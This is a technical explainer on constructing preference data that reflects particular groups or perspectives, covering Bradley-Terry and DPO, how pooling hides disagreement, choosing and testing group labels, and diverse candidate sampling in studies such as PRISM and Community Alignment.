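# Building preference data to align a language model with a particular group or perspective

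## Preference data and what is lost when groups are pooled

Preference data record which of two answers to the same prompt a person, or a program standing in for a person, judged better. Developers of large language models use these data after two earlier stages of training. Pre-training on a large body of text teaches a model to continue almost any passage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example answers, so that it can hold something like a conversation. Unlike example answers, preference data show which of two fluent and plausible replies people would rather receive. They are also often easier to obtain, because choosing between two answers takes less skill than writing a good one.

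Preference data is made up of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" as an illustration. In an invented pair on that question, the chosen answer recommends closing more streets to cars because the air would be cleaner and cycling safer. The rejected answer recommends keeping present access because some residents cannot walk far. The pair does not record who made the choice or why.

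In standard pairwise collection, the usual way to gather such pairs, researchers ask annotators (people who judge answers to produce training data) which answer is better, then pool the replies. They don't specify a perspective to judge from or record the annotators' reasons. When people with different experience judge systematically differently, pooling averages out the difference. Researchers who want to keep this difference build pairs that reflect the judgement of one group or one perspective. A group means people who share an attribute or an experience, and a perspective means a consistent way of judging, either held by a group or an individual or written down as criteria.

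### How developers make a standard set today

Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, divides the work into three stages: producing candidate answers, judging them, and converting the judgements into a form that a training algorithm can use. People did the judging in early systems. Song describes a shift since then to judge models, which are language models that score or compare texts, largely because of cost and consistency.

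*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) is a recent and unusually well-documented case from Japan. The team trained two models from scratch, with 8.6 billion and 32.1 billion parameters, and also released the preference data. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they drew prompts mostly from the SFT data and had each SFT model write four answers to every prompt. A judge model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10 on most prompts, and for safety from 1 to 5 on a set of safety prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

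Liu and colleagues then kept a helpfulness pair only if its best answer scored above 6 and its worst scored at least two points lower. They also dropped any pair in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that length alone would not distinguish good answers from bad ones. They trained the smaller model on 154,561 pairs and the larger on 144,131.

The judge's instructions call for a "strict and impartial grader" who weighs usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity, and they mention no group or point of view. The judge writes a short justification before each score, but only the score is used to form pairs. On the car-free streets question, such a judge would give each answer one score, and the data would contain no record of what the residents disagree about. This goes further than pooling, because there is no disagreement among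 annotators to begin with.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes nearly the same recipe, in which a judge model (Gemini 3.5 Flash) evaluates four candidates per prompt and the best is paired with the worst. Its developers collected no human preference labels because they lacked the resources. The Japanese team tried to keep length from deciding which answer was chosen, while the Cantonese team required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. The two sets were built at about the same time and in about the same way, yet they reflect different ideas of a better answer. A standard set therefore does carry a perspective, though its builders have not named it as one.

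### From choices to scores

To train on comparisons, a developer needs a rule connecting choices to some quantity that a model can learn. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

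Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $\succ$ means "wins against", $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance that the first answer wins depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% at a gap of 0, about 73% at a gap of 1, and about 88% at a gap of 2. If the gap is negative, the first answer usually loses.

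A reward model is a network trained on comparisons to produce these scores. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model.

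Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from the known solution to the RLHF problem: the best language model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this equation expresses the score of an answer through the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

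$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. In each pair, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the trained model close to the reference model.

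Each fraction measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Liu and colleagues used, the gap inside the brackets is 0.69, and the model's implied probability that the chosen answer is preferred is two in three. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, most strongly for pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round.

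### What a pooled score hides

Neither formula has a variable for the person who judged. Let A be the answer that recommends closing more streets and B the answer that recommends keeping access, and suppose two equal-sized groups of residents compare them many times. The first group prefers A in 90% of comparisons and the second in 20%. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) gives the score gap that best fits such data as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of comparisons that A wins.

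| Whose comparisons | Share preferring A | Best-fitting score gap |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 90% | 2.20 |
| Second group | 20% | −1.39 |
| Both, pooled | 55% | 0.20 |

The pooled score gives everyone a 55% chance of choosing A, which is 35 percentage points too low for the first group and 35 too high for the second. It also ranks A above B, although the second group chose B four times in five. More comparisons from the same people would make the 55% estimate more precise but would not correct these errors. A town in which every resident found the two answers almost equally good could produce the same 55%, and a reward model fitted to the pooled data would score the answers the same way for both towns.

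The figure also depends on who is recruited. If nine in ten annotators came from the first group, the pooled rate would be 83% and the gap about 1.59, even if no one's opinion changed.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair before training, which discards still more information. In the example, A would win that vote, and the pair would look the same in the data as one on which everybody agreed.

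With three or more answers, pooling tends to favour compromise. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem about the ideal case, in which the developer knows every pairwise choice rate and each answer can take any score. A Bradley-Terry fit then ranks the answers by Borda score, the probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. In a modified version of the example, a third answer, C, recommends closing a few streets and exempting some drivers. Each group now slightly prefers its own answer to C, by 60 to 40, and strongly prefers C to the other group's answer, by 95 to 5. In the pooled data, C beats A in 67.5% of comparisons and beats B just as often, so it gets the highest score even though neither group likes it best. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that Borda's rule rewards bland options over distinctive ones that draw both strong support and strong opposition.

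Pooling also loses strength of feeling, because each comparison counts once however much it matters to the person making it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats this as a form of hidden context, meaning facts that shape a judgement but are missing from the data. In one of its examples, low-income students, who are a minority, care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, which are US federal grants based on financial need, but ordinary preference learning gives their preference too little weight.

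Pooling is defensible in part because annotators misread answers and click the wrong button, and averaging is the right treatment for such mistakes. Halpern and colleagues grant that the standard methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Wu and Bodhwani add that aggregation is useful when a system must choose one action, as when a city council must either close a street or leave it open. But a single Bradley-Terry fit does not distinguish mistakes from sincere differences in preference. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes such a fit as treating variation in preferences as noise around a ranking on which everyone agrees. Disagreement has several causes and only some of it is worth preserving, but the pooled data no longer show which disagreements those are.

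Testing on pooled data can hide the damage done by training on it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two equal groups, one of which picks option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts 50% overall, matching the population. The case shows only that such errors can cancel out, but common evaluation practice would not catch them. For example, although *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) studies adding reasons to preference pairs, it asks the judge model that compares the finished systems only which response is "more helpful, harmless, and concise".

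### Three aims that share a name

Researchers who object to averaging disagree about what should replace it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three aims, and later work has largely kept its terms.

A model with Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public regards as acceptable at a given time. Asked about car-free streets, such a model would set out the arguments for broad closure, for closure with exemptions, and for keeping current access. Somebody has to decide which views count as reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance.

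Distributional pluralism means matching a population's spread of views. If half the residents want broad closure, the model should give that answer half the time. This suits simulated surveys and other uses in which the model represents a whole population. In the worked example, the pooled rate of 55% is misleading as a score for either group, but it would be a sensible target for distributional pluralism, provided that choices between two answers can stand in for opinions. One drawback is that the model will often express a harmful opinion if many people hold it.

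In steerable pluralism, a model receives a prompt together with an attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, and its answer should faithfully reflect that attribute. A model told to prioritise people with limited mobility, for example, should consistently reason about the streets with that priority. Wu and Bodhwani stress that the test is whether the answer is faithful to the attribute. A model may change its answer sharply when given a group's name and still be reproducing a stereotype of the group. Sorensen and colleagues also worry about attributes so broad that they hide differences among the people they describe, and they point out that someone must decide which attributes are acceptable to steer towards.

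Most of the work on group-specific preference pairs pursues steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by aim and by whose judgements defined success. They recorded 16 entries under steerable pluralism, seven by country or region and nine by subgroup. Such papers make claims about identifiable people, who can be asked whether the claims are true.

### Where pairs for one group can come from

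One remedy for what pooling loses is to name the group in the model's input, which is known as conditioning. This works because An and colleagues derive their formula for a fixed context, and the group can be part of that context. The same two answers can then appear twice in the data with the marks reversed, and one model can hold a gap of 2.20 for the first group and −1.39 for the second. How best to train such a model, or whether to train a separate one for each group, is a question for after the data exist.

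The obvious first step is to record each annotator's group along with the choice, but this does not explain why the group made that choice. The second group may have preferred B on this prompt because they liked the argument about residents who cannot walk far, or because they found A's tone preachy. These two explanations predict different choices on the next prompt. Researchers therefore look for evidence that explains the choice, and they get it from three sources.

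Written criteria state what makes one answer better than another. For the second group, one criterion might be that a good answer explains how people who cannot walk far will reach their homes. A judge model can score any number of candidate answers against that criterion, much as the judge for LLM-jp-4 applied its six general qualities. The best-known precedent is Constitutional AI, which, according to Song, produces preference labels through critique and revision guided by principles in ordinary language. Anyone can read the criteria and dispute them, but they represent the group only as well as the people who wrote them do.

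A rationale is an annotator's own free-text explanation of a judgement. A resident who picks B might write that her father needs the car to get to his clinic. Her explanation ties the choice to a feature of the answer, and it comes from someone the data are meant to represent. Writing it takes her longer than clicking on a choice.

Generated reasons come from a language model, which explains a choice as a member of the group might, often using a persona, a short description of such a person. They cost very little, so a developer can have one for every pair in a dataset as large as LLM-jp-4's. But the resident with the father and the clinic is no longer consulted, and the model's prediction of what she would say replaces her own reasons.

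## Choosing the groups and the people who speak for them

Criteria, rationales and generated reasons all have to represent someone's perspective. The two groups in the car-free streets example were already defined, but a developer has to decide what defines a group and then check that the definition is related to how people judge.

### What can define a group

Most datasets define groups by demographic attributes such as age, gender and ethnicity. Annotators can report these in a minute, recruitment platforms can filter by them, and census figures show how common they are. Wu and Bodhwani think such labels work best for defining a population and checking who is in it. The labels' usefulness also depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports links between annotators' identity and their judgements of toxicity or hate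 speech, but no consistent links for sentiment or word similarity.

Country is just as easy to record, but people can belong to several. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) prefer country of birth or of longest residence, because current residence may reflect a recent move and some annotators with several nationalities report whichever one earns the most on crowd-work platforms. Values also vary within countries. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) analysed the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, and found that US respondents' answers varied widely on nearly half the questions. Religion, income or occupation predicted some values better than country did.

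Lived experience is closer to what is supposed to shape a judgement. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. But people with a particular experience are harder to find, and screening for it may require them to disclose something sensitive.

The values people profess can predict their judgements well. According to Xu and Jurgens, moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. But a developer must give everyone a questionnaire before knowing who belongs to which group, which Saakyan and colleagues call costly and hard to scale. Attitudes also don't always help much. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) tested three attitude scales and found a significant effect only among people who scored high, but not very high, on one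 of them.

Finally, a developer can group people whose past judgments were similar. This needs no personal data, but a statistical cluster may not correspond to any community. Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking that the cluster reappears when the data are resampled, that it predicts answers to new questions, and that it improves on simple descriptors. The developer also can't recruit a cluster's members in advance, and those members can't know that a model is presented as speaking for them.

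### Testing whether a label explains judgements

Before building on a label, a developer can test it with a mixed-effects regression, which splits each rating into parts:

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{g(i)} + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$H_{ij}$ is the rating that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$, and $\beta_0$ is the average rating in a baseline group. The group effect $\beta_{g(i)}$ is how far the annotator's group lies above or below that baseline. $u_i$ is the annotator's tendency to rate high or low, $v_j$ is the item's tendency to attract high or low ratings, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. The group effect is a fixed effect, estimated as one number per group. The annotator and item terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from normal distributions whose spreads it estimates.

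*Who and What?* (2026) recommends including the random effects even for tasks with little subjectivity. Without $u_i$, fifty ratings from one harsh resident would count as fifty separate pieces of evidence that her group is harsh. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), gender had no significant effect on labels once the model allowed for differences between tweets and between annotators. Differences between tweets affected the labels far more (variance 33.72) than differences between annotators (5.54).

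*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports a regression on the POPQUORN dataset, in which 262 people rated the offensiveness of online comments. The coefficients, in points on the rating scale, were 0.184 for Black annotators and −0.104 for white annotators, both measured from the same baseline. Black annotators therefore rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher on average than white annotators did. The coefficient for women was −0.022, close in size to its standard error of 0.020, so it gives no good reason to separate women from men on this task.

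A group label can have a statistically significant effect and still explain little of the variation between annotators. Saakyan and colleagues fitted the model to eight safety datasets with and without a group term, and used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the term improved the fit by more than chance would allow. Demographics improved the fit in six datasets, as did cultural zone, a grouping of countries by surveyed values. Cultural zone also improved the fit beyond what demographics achieved in six. But demographics reduced the variance between annotators' personal baselines by only 5.25% on average, and cultural zone by 5.08%.

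If a developer tries enough labels, some will also pass by chance. An apparent gender effect in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* disappeared after correction for multiple tests.

A group effect on ratings changes preference pairs only if it varies from answer to answer. Suppose the second group of residents rates every answer half a point lower than the first. The regression would show a clear group effect, but both groups would rank the answers identically, because $\beta_{g(i)}$ cancels in the difference between two ratings. A developer can look for an effect that varies by adding an interaction between the group and some feature of the answer, such as whether it recommends more closures, or by fitting a logistic regression to the choices themselves. In the car-free streets example, the groups' log-odds of choosing A were 2.20 and −1.39, so the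 group coefficient in the logistic regression would be about 3.6 in size.

### Five datasets compared

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built DEM-MoE, a model that routes each text through different subnetworks, or "experts", depending partly on the annotator's demographics. They also measured how much annotators agreed in five datasets, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. To measure how strongly demographics predicted the ratings, they used ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero.

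| Dataset | Annotators | Agreement (α) | Attribute with the largest coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 123 | 0.241 | Race (0.56) |
| Offensiveness | 262 | 0.287 | Age (1.35) |
| Doctor–patient communication | 589 | 0.287 | Age (2.53) |
| Politeness | 506 | 0.440 | Race (1.43) |
| Toxicity | 17,172 | 0.272 | Age (2.06) |

The safety data have the lowest agreement but also the weakest demographic signal, so low agreement alone is not evidence that groups differ. Safety ratings run from 1 to 3 and the others from 1 to 5, which by itself would make the safety coefficient smaller, but doubling it to adjust for this gives 1.12, still the lowest of the five.

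These coefficients are best used for rough ranking. The offensiveness ratings again come from POPQUORN, but in the earlier regression no age band under 55 differed from the baseline by more than 0.19 points, far less than 1.35. Xu and colleagues also name only three datasets with enough demographic signal for their experts to use: doctor–patient communication, politeness and offensiveness. They leave out toxicity, despite its large age coefficient.

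DEM-MoE did well where disagreement was high and demographics predicted ratings. On the safety data it did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model, probably because it routes by demographics, which were only weakly related to the ratings there. A developer who finds a relationship that weak should look for another way to define the groups.

### Recruiting people

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey. The developer defines the target population, sets quotas for its subgroups, recruits through several channels to reach people whom a single platform would miss, and records annotators' attributes. The developer can then use those attributes to weight each group's answers to match its share of the population, which is called post-stratification.

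In the car-free streets example, support for A was 83% in a sample with nine in ten annotators from the first group. Weighting the first group's comparisons by 0.5/0.9 and the second group's by 0.5/0.1 brings support back to 55%. But each comparison from the second group, including any mistaken ones, then counts nine times as much as one from the first. Weighting also can't supply opinions from people who were never asked. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that, without adequate cultural representation, about 10% of the items in the datasets they examined would probably be labelled safe even though people from some cultural background would judge them unsafe.

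Quotas help only with the attributes they cover. For the doctor–patient data, Xu, Derricks and colleagues recruited on Prolific, an online platform, aiming for equal numbers of men and women and roughly equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and other annotators. They acknowledge that people on Prolific tend to be younger, better educated and more at ease with technology than the general population. The annotators also had to imagine themselves as the patients, who were men with prostate cancer, but the quotas did not require anyone to have had the disease.

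The number of annotators in each group also matters. If annotators' personal baselines have a standard deviation of $\sigma_u$, the average of $m$ annotators has an error of about $\sigma_u/\sqrt{m}$ from the choice of people alone. With $\sigma_u = 0.6$ points, that is 0.42 points for two annotators and 0.13 for twenty. Having the same two people judge a thousand more items would not reduce the 0.42-point error. Individual annotators are also inconsistent. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four tasks in which annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. Giving people some items twice would show how much of a group's apparent disagreement comes from this inconsistency.

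Combining attributes quickly leaves few annotators in each group. The 589 people in the doctor–patient data had 478 different combinations of recorded attributes, an average of 1.2 people per combination. Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, in which a small group's estimate is based partly on data from larger groups, provided that the developer states the assumptions behind it.

### Keeping only the groups that agree

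Zhu and colleagues removed disagreement within groups from their data. Their method, DVMap, gives each World Values Survey respondent a profile of eleven attributes, including country, age, income, occupation and religion. For each question, it computes the Shannon entropy of the answers from everyone who shares a profile, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share giving answer $k$. Entropy is zero only when everyone gives the same answer. DVMap discards every combination of profile and question with entropy above zero, about 9.2% of the samples, and trains a model to predict the remaining answers.

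The filter improved accuracy in DVMap's test. A four-billion-parameter model predicted 44.3% of answers correctly before training, 46.5% after training on majority answers with the disagreements left in, and 47.9% after training on the strictly filtered data. However, DVMap's main test set comes from the same filtered corpus, so it can't measure how well a model handles profiles whose members disagree.

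Most of the apparent "consensus" in the data also consists of single answers. Only about 32.8% of the samples share a profile with another respondent, and the rest have zero entropy because each profile has only one answer. The rule favours groups with few respondents, since interviewing more people makes a group more likely to be thrown out. If 90% of a group hold one of two opinions, two randomly chosen members will agree 82% of the time, but ten will be unanimous only about 35% of the time.

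Both groups of residents in the car-free streets example would probably fail the test, since one splits 90 to 10 and the other 80 to 20. Yet group-specific pairs are meant to capture the difference between them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles describe typical members of a group and miss individual traits and experience. A developer who wants clean training examples could relax the rule to require a minimum number of respondents and a clear majority, and keep the minority answers for evaluation.

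### Whose judgements models predict well

Perspectivist models are meant to predict each annotator's label instead of a single correct one. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. The algorithms used people's past ratings and no demographic information. For each annotator, they calculated how often other people rated the same texts differently and what share of the texts the annotator had not rated.

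Prediction error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement with others. This error is the squared error as a fraction of the squared width of the rating scale, so on a five-point scale the squared error rose by 0.4. Leaving more texts unrated had no significant effect (0.001, p = 0.158).

These models therefore work worst for people with unusual opinions, and there is no sign that a shortage of their ratings is the cause. But the study is correlational and didn't test the effect of an annotator supplying more or less data. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want high model performance should write guidelines that increase agreement. That is reasonable when people disagree because the instructions are unclear, but in group-specific data it could remove the differences that the developer set out to record.

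### Stereotypes, and what a label can support

Critics object that group labels harden stereotypes and hide variation within groups. The 5% figures from Saakyan and colleagues support this objection, since knowing someone's group does little to predict how that person will rate. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring an individual's view from a group average. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model can amplify a stereotype by producing a difference on a question where the groups agree.

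Saakyan and colleagues defend demographic labels as a useful proxy when better predictors, such as values or past behaviour, cost too much to collect. A regression can test whether a label stands in for experience on a given task. In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' history with the police and courts predicted their ratings of respect, while age, gender and race did not, although one of the three annotator groups had only two members.

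The test only partly addresses the objection. A label that passes supports claims about group averages on the kind of material tested, but it doesn't make individuals easier to predict. A developer also needs preference pairs on which the groups agree, so that the model can learn when naming a group should make no difference and is less likely to invent one.

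## Writing candidate answers on which groups can differ

The people a developer recruits can only choose between the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grieving user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want the reply to affirm the user's faith, and others would prefer a secular reply about healing taking time. If every candidate answer is secular, both groups have to pick a secular one, and the data won't show that they differ about religion.

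The Bradley-Terry formula shows why recruiting more annotators wouldn't help. Suppose religious content adds 2 points to an answer's score for one group and doesn't change the score for anyone else. If a religious answer is otherwise as good as a secular one, the first group picks it 88% of the time and everyone else 50%. If both answers are secular, neither gets the 2 points, and the choice depends on qualities such as clarity and tone, on which the groups may well agree. If they do, even a million such comparisons would suggest that the groups want the same thing.

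### PRISM and its 21 models

Developers usually sample candidate answers by running the same prompt through a model several times at a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely next word. Some developers also sample from several models, hoping for more variety.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) took its candidate answers from 21 models. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first completed a survey about their backgrounds, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. Kirk and colleagues then asked each of them to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community. The participants held 8,011 conversations in total.

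Up to four models answered each opening prompt. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, and the participant then rated two of its answers at a time. Kirk and colleagues found that these later answers were more alike in style and content than the opening ones, and that their scores were closer together. They also told the models to stay within 50 words so that length wouldn't sway the ratings, but this leaves little room to develop a point of view.

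PRISM remains useful because it links judgements to detailed profiles of the people who made them. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, uses it because few other datasets have the features needed to learn individual preferences. PRISM's participants and topics were chosen to elicit disagreement, but its design does not ensure that the four answers to a prompt express different values.

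### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models' answers vary as much as people's preferences do. They measured values on two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as greater reliance on reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in public decisions.

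The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked the best of four short answers. The researchers had selected three of the answers to vary along a value dimension, usually one for each end and one balanced. The fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", the traditional answer praises hard work, while the secular-rational one recommends self-compassion.

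About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. A secular-rational or self-expression choice on these prompts scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's averages on the two dimensions give a point on a chart. In every country the points clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share fell in each of the four quadrants. The spread of points was similar across countries, so country would have been a poor way to define groups on these prompts.

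The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. A judge model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with the balanced one that the participants had seen. In English, nearly all the models fell in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. The pattern was similar but looser in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values. Newer models may behave differently from those tested, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

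Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched 41% of human preference scores. They calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure therefore describes how much of the human range the models covered, not how many of their answers people liked.

People often liked the default answer best, choosing it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The main analysis excludes these choices because the default usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, which gave people two answers of that kind. This also excludes many cases in which people were content with what a model normally writes. When the default choices were included, scores shifted towards self-expression, although many people in every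 country still scored on the survival side.

The individual scores also rest on very few choices. Of the 20 prompts a participant saw, about 14 concerned the two dimensions, or seven each if split evenly. Removing the default choices leaves a typical American with fewer than three choices per dimension. Someone picking at random among the three selected answers would get averages with a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, so some of the spread within each country is probably due to chance.

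### Asking one model for four different answers

How often a set of candidates contains at least one answer expressing a given value is its coverage of that value. If each answer has a probability $q$ of expressing the value, and the model writes each one without seeing the others, a set of $n$ answers has coverage

$$C = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With ordinary sampling and four answers per set, Zhang and colleagues found mean coverage of 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. If $q$ were the same for every prompt, 15% coverage would mean that about 4% of individual answers were traditional.

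Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They gave one model a single instruction: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes the four answers in order, with the earlier ones in its input, so it can make each new answer different. The instruction doesn't mention any particular value, such as religion or security.

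Mean coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. For 1,000 sets of four answers, that would mean roughly:

| Sets with at least one such answer | Ordinary sampling | Negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 150 | 600 |
| Survival | 300 | 530 |

The number of sets with no traditional answer falls from 850 to 400. To lower it that far by ordinary sampling, a developer would need about 23 answers per prompt if $q$ were constant and more if $q$ varied between prompts, which is too many for any annotator to compare carefully.

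Under ordinary sampling, all four of GPT-4o's answers to the procrastination prompt begin "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind. Under the new instruction, one answer defends slowing down for a conversation, another offers to talk through the unfinished task, and a third warns that chatting may be one more way to delay.

The judge model's mistakes could inflate coverage, since one miscoded answer is enough for a set to count. On the answers selected for the survey, the judge agreed with the researchers' labels in 80–84% of comparisons on the traditional dimension and 88–91% on the survival dimension. But under ordinary sampling, it coded only 15% of sets as containing a traditional answer, so mistakes can have inflated that figure by at most 15 percentage points. They could explain the rise to 60% only if the judge made far more of them on the deliberately varied answers.

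### Training on each kind of candidate

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether better coverage helps a model learn a preference. They took the opening prompts from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and prepared three sets of candidates: PRISM's original answers from 21 models, ordinary samples from Llama 3.3 70B, and negatively correlated samples from the same model.

No person supplied the preference labels for this experiment. GPT-4o marked as chosen whichever answer best expressed a target value, and the researchers repeated the process for each of the four values. They then tried four ways of steering two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters:

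- Prompting placed ten training prompts and their chosen answers in the model's input.
- SFT used only the chosen answers.
- DPO, applied after SFT, used three pairs per prompt, with the chosen answer set against each of the other three.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also applied after SFT, had the model write several answers to a prompt and favoured those that scored above their average. The "group" in its name is this batch of answers and has nothing to do with groups of people.

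GPT-4o then compared each steered model's answers with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% means that steering made no difference. For the smaller model, the win rates with PRISM's original answers and with negatively correlated ones were:

| Target value | Prompting | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 50% → 54% | 50% → 57% | 53% → 70% | 50% → 64% |
| Traditional | 51% → 53% | 56% → 70% | 56% → 81% | 58% → 83% |
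| Self-expression | 55% → 77% | 52% → 77% | 63% → 96% | 54% → 88% |
| Survival | 49% → 43% | 61% → 74% | 62% → 81% | 65% → 80% |

Across both model sizes, all three fine-tuning methods and all four values, negatively correlated candidates gave a higher win rate than either alternative. Asking one model for varied answers therefore produced better candidates than sampling 21 models separately. The exception in the table is prompting the smaller model towards survival values, which worked better with PRISM's answers. Gains were smaller for secular-rational values, where fine-tuned models reached win rates of only 55–70%, perhaps because the original models' answers already leaned towards those values.

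The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that this suits their question, which is whether a model can learn a given preference from a given set of candidates. The model is meant to learn the judge's preference, even if the judge interprets "traditional" slightly wrongly. This is a fair defence of the comparison between candidate sets, but it doesn't establish that people with traditional values would prefer the resulting model. The win rates also don't measure whether the model's answers remained accurate or useful.

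The smaller model, trained with DPO towards traditional values, had apparently learned to impersonate a kind of person. When the researchers asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, it began "As a budget-conscious consumer, I prioritize affordability" and described shopping for its family. For the dataset they later released, Zhang and colleagues told the model not to begin answers with phrases like "As a X" or "From Y perspective".

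### The released dataset

That dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five survey countries. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the candidate answers. In the first turn of a conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. In later turns, all four answers were negatively correlated. Annotators were told to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company or other people might value.

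| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
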